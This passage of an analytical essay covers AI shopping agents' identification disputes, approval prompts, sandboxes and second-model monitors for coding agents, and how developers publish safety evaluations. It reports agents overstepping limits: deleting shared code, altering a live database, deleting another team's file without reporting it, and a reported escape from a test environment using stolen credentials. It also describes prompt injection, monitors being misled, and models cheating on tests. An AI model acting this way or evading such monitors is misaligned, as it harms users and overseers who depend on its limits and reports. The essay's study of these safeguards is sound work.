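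The ruling covers only the anti-hacking law and its Californian counterpart, on the facts of this case. A footnote says that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. The law professor Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's post, noted that this leaves open whether Amazon could take action against the customers.

On 10 September the Ninth Circuit left its decision in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September, which accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court and relies on contract law instead of hacking law.

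Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's AI shopping agent. Meta had declined a request to remove Amazon from Muse. Amazon complained that the agent doesn't identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' login details. When it launched Muse, Meta said that the agent can't see passwords, which go into secure storage. According to the headline of TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026), Amazon also plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents.

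Amazon's spokesperson said such apps should "operate openly" and respect a company's decision about whether to take part. For Meta, these demands conflict, because an agent that operates openly is easy for Amazon to refuse.

### Friction or incentive?

The two mechanisms give different answers to the tests for telling friction from weak incentives.

The work of adding a login seems to be an important barrier to securing tool servers. Someone who runs an MCP server with real data on it has good reason to want a login, and would presumably accept one that took no work. The hosting company Smithery puts a shared login service in front of every server it hosts, so its customers don't have to build one. *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (2026) found in September that none of Smithery's servers were open, compared with 35% of servers hosted elsewhere.

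The 35% seems to rest on only seven servers out of about 20, so the true share could be anywhere from about 18% to 57%. But the result resembles what happened when web hosts turned on HTTPS for all their customers. All seven open servers used HTTPS, so their owners had adopted that older measure but not the newer one.

Some owners left their tokens empty even though replacing one with a random token takes a minute, so friction can't be the only reason. Many were probably running experiments they didn't think worth protecting.

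Meta and Perplexity could easily sign their shopping agents' requests, but they might lose access to shops by doing so. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that an agent visits 100 shops. Ten would turn away an outside agent if they recognised it, and four others block automated visitors that don't sign. The agent can use 96 shops if it doesn't sign and 90 if it does. Signing loses it six shops however easy signing is, so better tools can't help. In the earlier toy model, everyone adopted a measure once it was easy enough, but that was because the benefit was never negative.

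Signing would give an agent access to more shops instead of fewer if enough shops penalised unsigned agents. If 15 blocked them instead of four, an unsigned agent could use 85 shops and a signed one could use 90. The loss from signing also depends on whether unsigned agents can avoid detection. Amazon managed to block Muse even though, by its own account, Muse doesn't identify itself.

Sites often slow or block agents that run in data centres because their traffic looks automated, so at many sites a signature can only improve their treatment. Signing also protects operators of search crawlers and web archives against impostors who use their names. These operators should adopt signing once the standard settles, even if nobody forces them to. Agents that run in a customer's browser, like Comet, already get the same treatment as a human customer, and signing can't improve on that.

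### Who could impose a penalty

The makers of AI apps that connect to MCP servers are in much the same position as browser makers. Apps such as Claude Desktop and the coding tool Cursor can detect whether a server asked for credentials, as Chrome can detect whether a page came over HTTPS. If they refused every server without OAuth, they would cut off about 70% of those Zhou and colleagues counted. Refusing only servers with no login would still cut off 41%, a larger share than Chrome's label affected in July 2018.

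It would be easier to start with warnings on a few risky servers that lack logins. A server that reports the weather doesn't need a login, but one that runs commands or changes records does. Chrome also began its warnings with the riskiest pages. At the same time, hosting companies could make logins the default. A server that acts for a program rather than a person could use the kind of short-lived credential that package registries now accept from build services.

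The strongest candidates to enforce signed requests are companies such as Cloudflare, which filter traffic for many websites and could check signatures for all of them at once. They can't penalise every unsigned request, because people's browsers don't sign theirs. Meunier and Major stress that an unsigned request is not evidence that the sender is a machine or has something to hide. The first penalty, perhaps a lower rate limit or a refusal with a request for a signature, would therefore have to fall on traffic that already looks automated, which includes crawlers but not Comet.

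Agents that run in a customer's browser are easier to reach at the checkout. Visa and Mastercard, whose rules once led merchants to adopt HTTPS, could make shops bear the fraud losses on unsigned agent purchases, or charge lower fees on signed ones. Either change would give shops a financial reason to ask agents to identify themselves. Lower fees would also give shops a reason to let agents in instead of banning them as Amazon does.

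### Objections on privacy and competition

Identifying bots makes it easy for websites to block them selectively. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) gives the examples of a housing site that blocks bots checking for discriminatory listings, a government site that blocks bots tracking law enforcement, and a shop that blocks bots comparing prices. People who rely on automated tools to read the web anonymously would also lose their anonymity.

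One proposal is to use anonymous credentials. An organisation called an anchor vets bot operators and gives each a credential. When a bot visits a site, it proves cryptographically that it holds a credential from that anchor, without revealing which credential it is. The site can limit how many requests each bot makes and require a certain standard of vetting, but it can't identify a particular bot or link its visits.

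This design gives a site less control over bots. The site can't keep a list of banned bots or audit what a particular bot did, and an operator can collect several credentials if registration is easy. Rescorla and Barnes describe the design as an early draft without much security analysis. Meunier also helped write the architecture it builds on, so it isn't a rival group's project.

Perplexity raised the competition objection in court, arguing that Amazon wanted to promote its own AI tools and show customers more advertisements (Atkins, 2026, *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*). Several open-internet groups supported Perplexity, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Mozilla, which both helped found Let's Encrypt. Unlike encryption, identification gives websites a new power to choose their visitors.

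Amazon's spokesperson made the fair argument that food delivery apps need a restaurant's agreement before they list it, and that an online shop should have the same right. Agents also skip the recommendations that Amazon has built its pages around, and a shop has some claim to decide how it presents its goods. The argument is weaker when the shop is so large that customers can't easily go elsewhere, and when it sells a competing assistant.

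Another worry is that a few companies will decide which agents count as respectable. Small sites can't vet agents themselves because bots won't register with each one, so Rescorla and Barnes expect a small number of anchors to do it for them, possibly including the large networks that carry other sites' traffic. In its charter, the working group promises to avoid such bottlenecks and to publish guidance on the effects on the web's openness. Having several anchors follow common rules, as certificate authorities do, would spread the power more widely. But under any arrangement, a shop that wants no outside agents could still keep Comet out by refusing every credential, anonymous or not.

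## Approval prompts and sandboxes for coding agents

A shop can use a signed request to identify the company that runs an agent, but the signature doesn't limit what the agent does on its user's computer. Coding agents need such limits because they run commands there as well as writing code. For a long time Claude Code mostly relied on asking permission before it changed a file or ran a command. These prompts interrupt the user many times a day, and the user can stop them by switching the protection off.

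### Why agents ask and how people answer

Suppose Ben asks an agent to fix the checkout page of a small online shop. The agent edits a file and runs the tests, but it may also try to install a package or delete old data. A command can destroy data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the finished code, so Ben can't rely on reviewing the code afterwards. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent that deleted shared branches of code after misreading an instruction, and another that tried to alter a live database. Agents can also follow malicious instructions that someone has planted in a web page or file, an attack called prompt injection.

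That article reported that users approved 93% of prompts, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later reported 97%. Most requests are harmless, so these figures don't prove that users are careless. When OpenAI had a second model judge requests from its own staff's agents, the model approved 99% of them. Even a perfectly attentive user would approve nearly every request, and so would have little reason to expect the next one to be different.

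Anthropic tested attention more directly by hiring 1,053 professional testers and replacing one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked 13.6% of these commands. The rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, so fatigue made testers less likely to block the commands, but even fresh testers let most of them through. Developers may do better on real projects, because the testers had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment and Anthropic had a replacement for the prompts to promote.

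Independent surveys also suggest that many people don't look closely at approval requests. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked 107 software practitioners how they handle them. About 48% said they read the requests carefully, 21% said they approved them by default, and 34% said they had become less careful over time.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approved at least one kind of action without close review. The share was 61% among developers who carefully reviewed the agent's code and 67% among the rest. It was 70% among those who knew of a security incident or worrying practice involving agents, compared with 43% among those who didn't. This doesn't mean that knowledge makes people careless, but it gives little hope that warnings alone would help.

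Some prompts are impossible to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of them the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but Ben can't tell from it what the script does.

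Many users turn off permission prompts altogether. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions began in a mode that skips them. The typical Chrome user saw the browser's prompt about HTTP sites less than once a week, whereas a coding agent may show dozens or hundreds of prompts a day.

### How a sandbox replaces most questions

A sandbox is a set of limits that the operating system enforces on a program. In Ben's case it works roughly as follows:

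1. The coding tool lists the folders that the agent's commands may change, usually just the project folder, and the internet addresses they may reach.
2. It starts each command under those limits, which also apply to any other program the command starts.
3. The agent runs the tests and changes project files without asking.
4. When a command tries to use the network, a separate program outside the sandbox checks the address against the list.
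5. If the agent needs something else, such as a package from a new site, the tool asks Ben.

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains that a sandbox needs to limit both network and file access. The network limit keeps a hijacked agent from sending Ben's passwords away, and the file limit keeps it from changing the system to give itself network access. Both limits work even when Ben isn't paying attention.

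In Anthropic's internal use, sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84%. *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* (Betts, Gaitonde and Haugland) reports that Cursor's sandboxed agents stop 40% less often than unsandboxed ones. The two figures measure different things, and some of Cursor's unsandboxed users may already have been approving commands automatically.

If the 84% reduction holds, a developer who would have answered 100 prompts answers 16. In Anthropic's experiment, people at that stage of a session caught closer to 17% of dangerous commands than 5%, so the remaining prompts would work better but still miss most dangerous commands.

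### A second model in the user's place

Anthropic and OpenAI have since given many of the remaining decisions to a second AI model. In Claude Code's auto mode, actions such as reading files or editing the project go ahead unchecked. For riskier ones, Anthropic gives the second model the user's messages and the agent's commands, but leaves out the agent's explanations so that the agent can't talk it into approving a command. If the second model blocks a command, the agent looks for a safer way. After three blocked commands in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code prompts the user.

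In tests on real actions by Anthropic's staff, an early version of this system blocked 0.4% of harmless actions and missed 17% of the 52 actions in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The usual mistake was to treat a vague request as consent for something drastic. The later system blocked 89% of the commands in the experiment with the testers, but those commands were meant to be obviously dangerous.

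Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because people who chose auto mode may have been doing different work and a model did the grading.

In a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 prompt-injection attempts succeeded against Anthropic's models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded without auto mode, so the models themselves were already stopping nearly all of them. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was easier to mislead, and OpenAI's own screening cut the success rate against it from 19% to 6%.

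OpenAI's version, Auto-review, works alongside a sandbox and uses a second model to check only requests to go beyond it. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate this with 10,000 actions, of which 9,280 stay inside the sandbox and 720 go to the second model. It rejects seven, and the agent finds another way in four of those cases, leaving three for the user. They report that sessions stop for human approval about 200 times less often than under manual approval. They warn that testers have misled the reviewer, and that an agent hiding its intentions could make a dangerous request look harmless.

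Each method has its own costs.

| Method | Speed | Failed tasks | Set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval prompts | Work waits for the user | Few, since the user can allow almost anything | None |
| Sandbox | Some file operations slow down slightly | Some tools, such as Docker, don't work inside it | Little on a Mac; extra packages on Linux |
| Second model | Each check adds a short delay and some computing cost | It blocks a few harmless actions, usually at the cost of a retry | A company may need to list the services it trusts |

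Anthropic calls sandboxing "high-maintenance" because users have to configure it for each new capability. Cursor's agents kept retrying commands that the sandbox had blocked, until engineers changed the error message to show which limit was responsible. Such fixes shift work from users to the product's maker, which can solve a problem once for everybody, much as web hosts did with certificates. In August 2026 Anthropic also stopped charging Claude Code subscribers on its individual and Team plans for the extra computing that screening uses.

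### Which products contain agents by default

| Product | What a new user gets | What the user can choose instead | What administrators can impose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Screening by a second model, with the sandbox off | Add the sandbox, return to prompts, or skip checks | Require the sandbox and forbid skipping checks |
| Codex (OpenAI) | A sandbox without network access, with prompts for exceptions | Screening by a second model, or full access | Forbid full access and require screening |
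| Cursor | A sandbox without network access | Approve every action | Change the sandbox's limits |

Zed, a code editor, now also sandboxes its agent's terminal by default. Anthropic instead made auto mode the default on individual and Team plans in August 2026, and newer versions of Claude Code start in it on other plans too. Anthropic describes the second model used in auto mode as "not an isolation boundary" and says a sandbox or container still adds protection when nobody is watching the agent.

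Claude Code's sandbox limits shell commands but not the agent's built-in file tools, which follow separate permission rules. It doesn't run on Windows without a Linux layer. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code by default runs commands without it, though Anthropic documents how administrators can change this setting.

Company rules in Codex override users' own settings. But if Codex can't fetch rules delivered through the cloud and has no valid saved copy, it continues without them, according to OpenAI's *Managed configuration*. Administrators can also install rules on each computer.

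### Who penalises agents without containment

So far the pressure to use these measures seems to come from employers. OpenAI (2026) requires its staff to run Codex inside the sandbox, and blocks some internet addresses outright. Garner Health, an American company, made auto mode the default for all 550 employees. Garner's employees can still choose another mode, but an OpenAI developer who wants full access has to work without Codex.

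An employer's willingness to require a sandbox depends on how easy it is to run. An administrator can prevent Claude Code from starting without its sandbox, but developers on ordinary Windows then couldn't use it until they installed a Linux layer. A company that mostly uses Macs can impose the rule almost immediately, while one that mostly uses Windows has reason to wait.

Insurers and software marketplaces would find it harder to penalise developers directly, because finished code looks the same whether or not the agent worked in a sandbox. An insurer could instead ask a company for its administrators' settings. That would be easy for firms that already manage those settings centrally, but a burden for small firms and freelancers.

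### Mostly friction

Most holdouts would probably accept containment if it took no extra money or effort. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82% said they were more likely to grant an agent permission in a controlled or isolated environment. Containment also lets the agent work longer without interruption, so the developer gains speed as well as safety. The developer is often the first to suffer when an agent deletes something, so the externality is weaker than it was for HTTPS, though a leak of customers' data still harms others.

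Some evidence suggests that adoption rises when containment gets easier. About a week after OpenAI released Auto-review, it accounted for most of the tokens (units of text) that the company's staff used in the Codex desktop app. But those staff had an unusual interest in the product, and heavy users count for more in a share of tokens. Cursor's sandbox handles only a third of requests on the systems that support it, so even an easy option can leave most activity outside the sandbox.

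Users were already avoiding approval prompts before the defaults changed, which is the clearest sign that the prompts caused friction. By June 2026, about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written standing rules to allow certain commands, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Many of these rules allowed any Python program, which was the easiest way to avoid prompts but unsafe, because it is almost the same as allowing anything.

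The third test is whether people refuse a measure that is already easy to adopt. A Mac user can turn on Claude Code's sandbox with one command and nothing to install, yet a quarter of sessions across all systems started with the approval prompts off. This seems to suggest weak incentives, but sandbox users may also have to deal with blocked tools and unfamiliar settings, while skipping the prompts takes no further work. Like Herley's users, some of these developers were avoiding effort that outsiders might overlook.

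A critic could say that the new defaults only hide the risk from the user. Ben no longer sees the commands the second model approves, and may assume they are all safe. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who checks every action carefully, and it still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to live systems. Wu and colleagues found that only 20% of developers logged or audited what their agents did, so most would have trouble finding out later what the second model had approved.

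Approval prompts showed the risk to users, who mostly didn't look at it. A sandbox protects them even when they don't look, and asking fewer questions leaves room for better ones. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans presented for approval, but only 3% of requests for individual permissions. Some of the plan rejections must be about taste rather than danger, but they show that people exercise judgement when a question is worth their time.

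This works well for the many users who clicked through the prompts but poorly for the few who read them. Logs would help both groups. OpenAI logs its agents' approvals and blocked connections so that its security staff, who have time to review them, can investigate.

The new defaults may also change who is held responsible for harm. When a user clicks "approve", the toolmaker can blame the user for any harm that results, much as some European banks seem to blame customers for transfers that pass a two-factor check. The toolmaker has a weaker case when its own model gave the approval.

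## Publishing the results of AI safety evaluations

Anthropic reported that the second model in Claude Code's auto mode missed 17% of overreaching actions in an early test. People choosing between coding tools would want every rival's miss rate measured in the same way, but such figures are seldom available.

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or how it behaves, such as whether it will help plan a chemical attack or cheat on a task. Developers usually describe their evaluations in a system card (or model card), a document they publish with a new model. The developer therefore decides what goes into the card, although it has the most to lose from a bad result.

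### What a useful report contains

Suppose Lab A and Lab B each test a model on the same 100 hacking exercises. Lab A counts an exercise as solved if its model succeeds at least once in five attempts, while Lab B allows only one attempt. If Lab A reports a score of 67% and Lab B reports 30%, readers could think Lab A's model is more than twice as dangerous, even though the scores aren't comparable.

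| | Lab A | Lab B |
|---|---|---|
| Published score | 67% | 30% |
| Attempts per exercise | 5 | 1 |
| Chance of success on one attempt | 20% | 30% |
| Score with five attempts | 67% | 83% |

A model that succeeds 20% of the time has a 33% chance (0.8^5) of failing five times in a row, so it would solve 67% of the exercises within five attempts. Scored the same way, Lab B's model would solve 83%, which makes it the more dangerous of the two. This assumes that every exercise is equally hard. If some were nearly impossible, extra attempts would help less.

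A reader can spot the problem only if both labs explain what they did. A useful report covers:

- the exact version of the model
- the task, including how many questions or exercises it had
- the prompts and tools the model received, such as internet access
- the number of attempts and how the lab combined them
- who or what graded the answers
- the uncertainty (with one attempt at each of 100 exercises, a score of 30% fits a true rate of anywhere from about 22% to 40%)
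- anything the lab left out, such as failed runs or tests it dropped

The tools a model has during an evaluation matter because it may use them to cheat, for example by finding published solutions online. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) found that models passed an average of 41.5% of the tasks in a cybersecurity test, but only 26.1% without cheating. A lab that hasn't read the logs can't tell whether cheating raised its model's score.

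Grading errors can change a ranking even when the models stay the same. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) reports that correcting the grader of τ²-bench, a customer-service test, moved one model from ninth place to a tie for fifth.

Even the model's name may not be enough to identify the version tested. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) points out that the GPT-5 system card gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", while OpenAI's customers connect to dated versions such as gpt-5-2025-08-07. The card doesn't specify which dated version OpenAI tested. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, kept the name deepseek-chat through ten releases in nineteen months, so an old result under that name may describe a model that nobody can use any more.

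Anthropic comes closest to solving this. It says it tested the final version of Claude Opus 4.7, but some of its scores for dangerous abilities are the highest from several internal versions, some without safeguards. Taking the highest score is a cautious way to look for danger, but that score doesn't describe the product customers get.

### How much developers publish

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025), covers 13 companies and the flagship model each had in May 2025. Seven companies submitted their own reports, and the researchers compiled the other six from public sources. Two people scored every answer separately, agreed 89.4% of the time and settled the rest by discussion. Companies could then contest their scores.

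The average was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier. The drop overstates any decline in disclosure, because 55 of the questions were new, others had become stricter, and the list of companies had changed. But some companies did disclose less. AI21 Labs, for example, stopped disclosing how much computing power it had used for training. The results on testing are more informative than the average.

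| What companies disclosed | Companies, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Results of tests of the model's abilities | 12 |
| Which outside organisations they hire to test for risks | 5 |
| Results of risk tests, published at release | 4 |
| Code and prompts for repeating the ability tests | 2 |
| Code and prompts for repeating the risk tests | 1 |
| How far the training data overlapped with the test questions | 0 |

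The four that published risk results at release were AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI. Only IBM let others repeat its risk tests.

Products built on these models come with even less information. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked for public information on eight safety topics for each of 30 widely used agents. They found nothing for 135 of the 240 entries, or 56%. They found no results from the developer's own safety tests for 25 of the agents, and outside testing for only three. Nine agents had ability scores. The researchers gave companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four companies sent substantive comments.

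The index counted only information about the agent itself, so an empty entry doesn't prove that nobody did any testing. The agent may be built on a thoroughly tested model. This is a fair way to count, because an agent's tools and memory can create dangers that tests of the model alone miss.

By August 2026, it had become normal for companies that sell access to models to publish some safety figures. Abraham and Bucknall assessed the public documents of nine such companies using 29 questions and found that seven published safety figures. Only Anthropic even partly identified the exact version it had tested. None gave outsiders a way to check that the model they were using was the one in the report. One person assigned the scores, though a colleague checked the evidence for them.

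Longer model cards don't make omissions easy to find. Anthropic's card for Opus 4.7 has more than 200 pages. Free Systems' *Model Cards* turns 28 cards from nine labs into a set of trading cards, partly so that readers can compare two models side by side and see what is missing.

Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, studied a different set of tests, on subjects such as bias, privacy and environmental impact. They scored 186 reports that developers had published at release and 248 later sources, mostly from outsiders, on a scale from 0 (nothing reported) to 3 (enough detail to interpret the result). Developers averaged 0.77 and outsiders 2.64. Part of the gap arises because a developer who skips a subject gets a zero, while an outsider who skips it isn't in the sample. The developers' average is still strikingly low, since even a vague mention earns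 a 1.

### What testing costs

Running standard tests on an agent costs little for a large company. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of nine models on nine sets of tasks in coding, web browsing, science and customer service. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000, or less than $2 each. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the median cost of testing one agent on eight of the leaderboard's task sets at about $800 in model usage fees. Running everything five times to reduce the uncertainty would cost a lab about $4,000.

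Tests with people cost far more. Amazon commissioned a study with nearly 800 participants to find out whether its Nova 2.0 Lite model could help someone build a weapon, according to *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026). Even at a hypothetical $100 each, paying the participants would have cost about $80,000, a hundred times the median bill for testing an agent.

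The cost of staff time is harder to estimate. Each test may need its own set-up, and a small mistake in the code can spoil the results. Shared software saves evaluators from repeating much of that work. The leaderboard's software cut testing time from weeks to hours by running tests on hundreds of virtual machines at once, and it removed some common bugs. The UK's AI Security Institute offers a free tool called Inspect, which divides a test into the questions, the model's method of answering them and the scorer, and logs each run. *AstaBench* (2025), a set of scientific tasks for agents, uses tests in Inspect's format and calculates their cost from Inspect's logs. It applies a fixed list of prices so that a later price cut doesn't make one agent look cheaper than another.

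Shared software also spreads its errors to everyone who uses it. *Silent Instrument Errors* found three in the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which was built to make testing more reliable. Because the leaderboard's logs are public, outsiders could find the errors without running any agents. The maintainers confirmed all three and added notes to the leaderboard within five weeks. Outsiders cannot check a score in a system card this way if the company does not publish the logs.

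Results also come in many formats, including leaderboards, research papers and logs from different tools. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) proposes a single format that records who ran the test, which model they used, the settings, how they calculated the score and, where possible, the model's answer to each question. About 150 researchers commented on the design. With simplified field names, Lab B's result might look like this:

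```json
{
  "evaluator": "Lab B",
  "model": "b-model-2026-11-02",
  "test": "100 hacking exercises",
  "tools": ["command line"],
  "attempts_per_exercise": 1,
  "score": 0.30,
  "interval_95": [0.22, 0.40],
  "answers": "b-model-answers.jsonl"
}
```

If Lab A published a file like this with its answers, anyone could count how often its model succeeded on the first attempt and compare that with Lab B's model. Even with a shared format, a lab could choose not to fill it in.

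### Results that are unsafe to print

A full report on an AI model's biological weapons evaluation could help someone build a weapon. The questions may point to the hard steps, and the model's correct answers may explain them. Cybersecurity evaluations raise the same problem when they involve flaws that nobody has fixed.

A lab can publish a verdict instead. Amazon reported that the outside study had found Nova 2.0 Lite to be below its overall danger threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The study also found that the model meaningfully improved the scientific and technical parts of planning a radiological attack, and Amazon responded with stronger filters and more monitoring. Including the unwelcome finding makes the report more credible. But readers can't tell from a verdict alone how close the model came to the threshold or whether the threshold was sensible.

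Developers can publish more than a verdict without publishing the full report. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) offers a checklist of 28 items in six categories for reporting chemical and biological tests, with examples of good reporting. Experts can judge a test's quality from details such as the number of questions or who graded the answers, and these details don't help an attacker.

Labs can also share the dangerous details with only a few people. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) notes that several developers already share many details with bodies such as national AI safety institutes. Other experts, who might find faults in the methods, don't see those details.

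The need for secrecy explains why labs keep some questions and answers private, but not why a lab leaves out the model version or the number of attempts. Wan and colleagues similarly noticed that Anthropic and Google cite security as a reason for withholding some kinds of information, yet both describe how they protect their models from theft, where secrecy might seem more justified.

### Why a lab might stay silent

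A high ability score helps sell a model, while a published risk can put off customers and help someone who sues the company. Wan and colleagues offer this as an explanation for why 12 companies published ability results at release but only four published risk results. Risk tests can also be harder to run and more dangerous to describe, so the gap doesn't measure incentives alone. But publishing both is possible, since IBM did so in a form that others could repeat.

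Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people who worked on models at companies and non-profits. One said that evaluations are often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Another said that companies had stopped reporting environmental costs because the subject had become sensitive. The data also show a sharp fall in environmental reporting after the third quarter of 2023, even though companies that had published such figures before evidently knew how to produce them. Other interviewees blamed practical obstacles, including a shortage of staff and a lack of good methods for measuring things like harm to privacy.

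How much a lab loses by reporting a bad result also depends on whether its rivals report theirs. Suppose two labs each find that their model gives dangerous help in 5% of attempts. If only Lab A publishes this, cautious customers may take Lab B's silence as a sign of safety and move there. Lab B would do better to publish if customers instead assumed that its unreported result was worse than 5%. They are likely to assume that only when they know the test exists and most other labs report it. The first lab to report therefore loses the most, which is another case of the bootstrapping problem that Ozment and Schechter described for security protocols.

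Some customers reward openness. The three highest scorers in the Transparency Index (IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, averaging 78) all sell mainly to businesses, which have more reason than consumers to read what developers publish. The five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, all scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low score but gain little from a high one.

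### Testers from outside

An outside tester has less reason to hide a bad result, but needs access to the model. Anyone can buy access to a public model, though Abraham and Bucknall found that the terms of six of the nine companies could restrict outside testing. Cohere's terms explicitly mention benchmarking, while OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI ban uses connected with competing products, which could cover some tests. In July 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access under a clause of this kind, and press reports listed benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns.

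Abraham and Bucknall propose a legal "safe harbour" for testing in the public interest. Testers might qualify if they explained their methods, had no commercial aim and notified the company. This would protect academics more than security firms, which usually have a commercial aim.

Testers also need to know that they are testing the right model. Replicate, a company that runs models for others, identifies each version by a fingerprint calculated from its contents. A tester who records the fingerprint can later confirm that customers are getting the same version. No other company in the study offered this.

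Other tests need the developer's cooperation, because only the developer can let someone examine a model before release or read the internal logs after something goes wrong. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, to get information they needed for a task. OpenAI brought in METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

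On 9 October OpenAI said it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026), an Associated Press article, reported both sides' accounts. OpenAI said the dismissals weren't about safety concerns or speaking out, and that an investigation had found the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It gave no further details.

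Korbak said OpenAI's stated reason for firing him was the way he had communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. The researchers wrote in their letter that Balesni, who was working with other companies on keeping AI systems open to monitoring, had removed sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes the company fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In the letter, the researchers also urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors into the company.

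It is unclear from the public statements who is right. A company may have good grounds to dismiss people who mishandle secrets, even if they meant well. But whichever account is correct, the dispute could make other staff more careful about what they tell an evaluator, who, when working by invitation, learns mostly what the company and its staff choose to share. The researchers said they feared the dispute would make staff more careful in this way.

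Gray Swan, an AI security company, tests public models itself. According to its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, its researchers write the tests, run them on each new release and publish every result. The site has 17 sets of tests and reports on 78 models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the cheating test, which uses 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. In one run, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

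OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. With 25 scenarios, Gray Swan's choice of scenarios may explain a difference of a few points, but not one of 60. All the models faced the same tests, so their scores are comparable, unlike Lab A's and Lab B's.

The tracker weakens labs' incentive to withhold results. If Gray Swan will publish a cheating rate for Gemini anyway, Google gains little by withholding its own, and a lab with a low rate gets a result that customers may trust more than the lab's own claims. But Gray Swan can't test models that a lab uses only internally. It also keeps its questions private to prevent developers from training on them, so readers have to trust its grading.

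### What the law requires

Three laws now push the largest developers to test their models or report on them. In the table, "operations" are the calculations a computer performs while training a model.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the fullest duties | Makers of models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 operations | Developers of models above 10^26 operations with yearly revenue over $500 million | Much the same companies as in California |
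| Main duties | Test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents to regulators | Publish a safety framework and, with each new model, a summary of risk assessments; report serious incidents within 15 days | Publish a safety framework; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Largest penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
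| Start | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

Under the European law, information goes mostly to regulators. A voluntary code of practice sets out one way to comply, and companies that sign it send the EU's AI Office a report on each covered model. They publish summaries only where needed to deal with the risks. The code also calls for independent outside evaluators, with some exceptions. Most large Western developers signed, but Meta refused and xAI signed only the part on safety and security.

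California's law does more for the public, because companies must publish the summaries when they release the model and must say how far outside evaluators took part. A company may black out details to protect trade secrets or public safety, but must explain in general terms what it removed and keep the full version for five years. The law also protects safety staff who report catastrophic dangers to the authorities or to their own managers, but this protection doesn't cover conversations with an outside evaluator such as METR.

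The maximum fines differ greatly as a share of revenue. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, California's maximum for one violation is 0.2% of revenue and Europe's is 3%. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, California's is 0.005%. A company that size is more likely to worry about the publicity than the fine, though CISA attached no fine at all to its deadline for memory-safety roadmaps.

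Abraham and Bucknall's survey covers reporting soon after California's law took effect, but they didn't check compliance. The five large American labs in their sample (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI) all published safety figures. Some of those figures date from before 2026, so they can't all be attributed to the law. The two companies that published none were Mistral and DeepSeek. That doesn't show that either broke a law, since European rules let a company send results to the regulator without publishing them, and California's rules apply only to very large models.

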